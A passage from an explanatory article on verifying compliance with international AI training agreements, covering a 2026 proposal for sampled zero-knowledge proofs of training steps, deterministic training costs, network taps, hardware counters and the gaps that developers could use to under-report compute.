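| Interviews | Inconsistencies in what staff say | Staff may lie successfully |
| National intelligence | Spying and intercepted messages | Other countries can't easily check the findings |

Re-execution is a problem because neither state would give the other its weights. Baker and colleagues suggest doing it on a small "trusted cluster". The inspecting state would supply and guard the computers, while the inspected state would control what information left the building. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Verification for International AI Governance* describes a similar, mutually verified data centre as possible within a few years, given serious effort. An AI system could also examine the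 secret material and release only its verdict. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) estimates that this could be feasible in one to four years.

The verification layers that rely on people could start soonest. Hundreds of people work on a leading model (OpenAI named 287 contributors to GPT-4, and Meta named 529 to Llama 3), so a violation would be hard to keep secret. That protection will weaken as AI takes over more of the engineering. Baker and colleagues expect that states could evade the technical layers until researchers make substantial progress on them.

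### A blueprint for proving samples

Peigné, Nguyen and Wang work at a policy institute in Paris and at Sorbonne University. Their paper, a June 2026 preprint still in its first version, argues that the high cost comes from how earlier systems construct proofs, not from zero-knowledge proofs as such. They propose the following procedure:

1. Before training, the developer writes a precise specification of one training step, including the layers, number formats and order of additions. It publishes a hash that commits it to this specification, the dataset and the starting weights.
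2. The auditor picks random examples from the committed dataset, and the developer proves that a first training step on them follows the specification.
3. During training, the developer's software hashes six sets of intermediate values in every layer at every step and links the hashes in a chain.
4. Devices on the network hash the data that passes between servers.
5. When training ends, the auditor signs the last link of the chain. Only then does it reveal a random number that it committed to before the run. This number determines which steps, layers and values the developer must prove.
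6. The developer loads the saved weights for each chosen step, repeats the step on its own GPUs and proves that the chosen values are right.

A public program reads the specification as a private input while making the proof, and the auditor sees only the specification's hash. Peigné and colleagues say the auditor could still infer the model's approximate size and number of layers.

The method's equations also describe how a GPU multiplies, adds and rounds floating-point numbers. The model therefore doesn't need to be converted to integers, and the proof covers the computation that actually trained it. Proving each operation takes a lot of computation, since one multiplication and addition requires about 90 equations.

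Consider one matrix product in Llama 3.1 405B, with 2,048 rows and 16,384 columns in the result. It has about 34 million entries, and each is a sum of 16,384 products. The developer proves only 4,605 entries, chosen at random. If at least 1% of the entries are wrong, the chance that the sample misses all of them is at most

0.99⁴⁶⁰⁵ ≈ 10⁻²⁰

A single wrong entry would almost certainly go undetected. Freivalds' check would test the whole matrix product with less computation, but adapting it to rounded numbers is one of 13 open problems the paper lists.

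The proofs can also include a running total of the operations used. Each step's proof adds that step's operations to the previous total and fails if the new total exceeds a limit the developer declared at the start. A regulator could set that limit at the legal threshold.

### Making every run repeatable

Hashes of intermediate values are useful only if a re-run reproduces every bit. Peigné and colleagues measured what this costs by training a 7-billion-parameter Llama model on one server with eight H100s:

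| Text length | Ordinary step | Deterministic step | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,048 tokens | 531.8 ms | 540.3 ms | 1.6% |
| 4,096 tokens | 999.1 ms | 1,038.0 ms | 3.9% |
| 8,192 tokens | 1,129.9 ms | 1,222.0 ms | 8.2% |

Nearly all of the extra time goes on the backward pass through attention, which gets slower to fix in place as texts get longer.

A run the size of Llama's uses about 2,000 times as many GPUs, and developers usually split each layer among the GPUs in a server, so the GPUs have to add up their partial results at every layer. NVIDIA's standard software doesn't always add them in the same order, and the settings that fix the order reduce the connection's speed by 64% to 89%. Peigné and colleagues expect that specially written software could avoid most of this loss, but they haven't built it.

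Bit-for-bit checks would also flag some accidental errors. Faulty chips occasionally change a value without anyone noticing, and the paper estimates 100 to 1,000 such events in a run of this size. An auditor would need a way to tell these events from deliberate changes that a developer disguised as faults.

### Listening to the network

Without an independent record, the developer could invent a complete and consistent set of hashes for a training run that never happened. The blueprint therefore relies on network taps. In the stronger version, the auditor owns a device that copies and hashes everything passing between servers. During a challenge, the developer must show that the values it committed to also appear in that traffic.

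The weaker version uses programmable network cards that many data centres already have, and relies on the cards' own attestation. Speed is a problem because a modern connection carries 400 gigabits (50 gigabytes) a second, while NVIDIA's BlueField-3 card can hash only about 10 gigabytes a second, according to the paper.

Matching the traffic to the model is even harder, because NVIDIA's communication software splits and combines data in ways that depend on its settings, and the format has no stable public description. Baker and colleagues also note that a tap is useful only if the data is unencrypted or the inspector has the key.

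*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) proposes hashing everything that enters or leaves a data centre. The title refers to the problem that rival states may have no chip they both trust to do the hashing.

### The estimates for Llama 3.1 405B

Each copy of the model's weights takes up about 810 gigabytes, so copies from the last 100 steps take up 81 terabytes, which is modest for a large data centre. To repeat an update, the developer also needs the optimizer state. If that consists of two 32-bit running averages per weight, each copy grows to about 4 terabytes and 100 copies take up about 400. Keeping the weights alone for 100,000 steps would take 81,000 terabytes, so the developer would have to delete old copies and either prove the chosen steps first or recreate those steps from occasional checkpoints.

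The paper puts the total extra cost to the developer at 2% to 10% of a $100 million run. Most of these figures are estimates:

| Item | Share of training cost | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Deterministic training | 1.6–8.2% | Measured on the 7-billion-parameter model |
| Hashing intermediate values | 0.5–1.5% | Estimate for improved software; an existing version adds 1.6–3.3% |
| Storing 100 copies of the weights | Under 0.1% | Estimate |
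| Proving the sampled values | About 0.33% | Estimate |

Peigné and colleagues expect a deployable proof of concept within about 36 months, or by around mid-2029. One of them has since sought funding to develop the theory. Manifund's *Postdoc work on building affordable zero-knowledge protocols* (2026) says that if this project fails, the most likely reason is that no method proves both affordable and resistant to attack.

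### Why the two estimates are so far apart

The blueprint makes almost all of the proof of a training run unnecessary, but it doesn't make a full proof cheap. Training Llama 3.1 405B took roughly 1.9 × 10²⁵ multiplications. Proving every one would cost about 10¹⁸ dollars, assuming 90 equations per multiplication, a million equations per second on each GPU and $2 per GPU-hour (all figures from the paper). That is around ten billion times the cost of training, far more than the sceptics' figure of 5 × 10⁵ times.

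The paper estimates that proving one full training step would take seven hours on 1,024 GPUs and cost about $14,000, even with only 4,605 entries sampled from most matrix products. If a $100 million run has 100,000 steps, the training itself costs $1,000 per step. The plan behind the 0.33% figure therefore includes only ten full-step proofs, plus 10,600 narrower ones that each cover a single operation or a few layers.

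The $14,000 figure also looks too low for a complete step because it assumes a batch of only 2,048 tokens. A run of Llama's size with 100,000 steps would average about 156 million tokens per step, and each entry in a weight's gradient is a sum over all of them. Checking the same number of gradient entries over the full batch would take roughly 2,000 times as much work, or about $30 million per step. An auditor could also sample tokens from the batch, which would keep the proof affordable but leave most of each gradient unchecked.

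The paper's headline security figure also assumes a more expensive plan than its headline price does. If 1% of the steps are false, fully checking 1,000 random steps would miss every false step with a probability of about 0.00004, but it would cost around $14 million, even at $14,000 a step. Ten full checks would miss every false step 90% of the time. The narrower checks would help a lot if the false steps were wrong throughout, but much less if the developer had altered only one matrix product in each. If only one step in 100,000 is false, even 1,000 checks have a 1% chance of finding a false step, as Peigné and colleagues acknowledge.

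Sampling is much better suited to compute thresholds, because a developer has to cheat on a large scale to stay below one. Suppose it trains on α times as much data as it declared. A random check of the training inputs then misses the extra data with probability 1/α, so Q checks catch it with probability

1 − α^(−Q)

The developer in the earlier example trained on 3.9 times the declared data, which four checks would catch with 99.6% probability. If it had hidden only 10% extra data, catching it with 99% probability would take 49 checks. If the developer instead ran extra steps and left them out of its record, the network taps would count more exchanges between servers than the record could account for. Peigné and colleagues estimate that the proofs needed to check a compute limit this way would cost only $15,000 to $25,000.

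The two estimates are compatible. Proving an entire run remains infeasible, but proving samples could be feasible for claims about the bulk of it. Baker and colleagues accept the same limit for their own layers, with which they would expect to verify a rule about 90% of a model's training data, but not necessarily one about all of it. Neither approach could assure a government that a model was never trained on a particular short document about weapons.

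### What the blueprint leaves out

Peigné and colleagues started with dense models, which use all their weights for every token, because these are the simplest. Most leading models are now mixtures of experts. During training, the model's own computation determines which experts process each token, so the developer would have to commit to those choices and prove them too. The pattern of network traffic would also change with every batch.

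Reinforcement learning is also missing. The proof would have to cover how the model generated its own training data and how the developer scored that data. The paper suggests starting with tasks that a fixed rule can score, such as mathematics and code, because on other tasks the scorer is often another model, which would need its own training record.

The taps capture only traffic between servers, so the blueprint provides no independent check on the data that GPUs exchange inside a server. It also does not cover a run spread over several data centres, whose connections may belong to different companies or cross borders. Splitting runs like this may become a common way to avoid oversight. *Summary* (2026), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), describes simulations in which training spread over many linked sites can produce models on par with the leading ones.

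The basic procedure also doesn't prove that the starting weights the developer commits to are random. A developer could do most of the training in an undeclared data centre, present the result as its starting weights and then complete a short run that passes verification. Peigné and colleagues describe an extension to check where the weights came from, but say it isn't ready. Proof-of-Learning's statistical test for random weights might catch a crude attempt.

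### How ready the hardware is

Special hardware could avoid some of these problems by recording what each chip does. Ansari's April 2026 survey rates 20 mechanisms on a four-point scale, from "currently deployable" to "speculative". Those for monitoring computing use include:

| Mechanism | Rating | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Cloud companies' billing and usage records | Currently deployable | They miss private data centres |
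| Power monitoring | Currently deployable for rough detection | It can't distinguish AI training from, say, climate simulation |
| Software that recognises AI training | Currently deployable with cooperative providers | Nobody has systematically tested it against deliberate evasion |
| Identity checks on cloud customers | Near-term | Customers can divide their work among providers |
| Tamper-resistant operation counters in chips | Requires research and development | No working prototype |

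The mechanisms near the top of the table work best when the chips' owner cooperates. An agreement between rivals would need those at the bottom, and Ansari also places cryptographic proof of training among the least mature. NVIDIA's H100 already counts operations, but its counters are meant for finding software faults, and the owner can access them through the chip's firmware. Ansari cites an estimate that secure counters would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to get into enough chips.

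Peigné and colleagues are more pessimistic about custom chips, which they expect to take six to ten years. They add that a few companies control the designs, so a rival state would have little reason to trust them. The protected modes of existing chips have the weaknesses described earlier. According to *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026), these modes are also generally impractical for training the most powerful models, whose weights take up several terabytes.

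*Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) uses a different scale, which makes the blueprint's own timetable look ambitious. It allows two to three years for a technology that only needs integrating or scaling up, and five to ten for one that still lacks key components, of which the blueprint lacks several. Ansari also notes that developers can improve a model's performance by giving it more computing time when it answers, which no training threshold counts. A government could therefore verify the training total perfectly and still underestimate what the model can do.

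### An experiment that could settle the question

Peigné and colleagues consider the backward pass the riskiest part of their plan. Earlier systems have proved training steps for models converted to integer arithmetic. Nobody has proved a complete backward pass in a GPU's own floating-point arithmetic, even for a language model with a million parameters. They aim to do this, with gradients that match the GPU's to the last bit, and say that a fundamental obstacle would force a redesign.

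Success at that size would show that the equations work, but not that the method is practical for a model 400,000 times as large or that it can catch a developer who is trying to cheat.

A contest between two teams would be more convincing. One team would train several mixture-of-experts models with tens of billions of parameters, using hundreds of servers in two data centres and finishing with reinforcement learning. In some runs, it would secretly use 10% more data than it declared, add unreported steps or start from weights it had already trained. The other team would see only the published hashes, the tap records and the proofs, and would have to identify which runs had been misreported.

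Both teams would publish the slowdown, the resources the proofs required and the number of honest runs wrongly flagged. If the auditors caught nearly all the false runs, wrongly flagged almost no honest ones and slowed training by less than 10%, governments could reasonably base a compute threshold on the method. They would still need inspectors, satellites or informants to find undeclared data centres.
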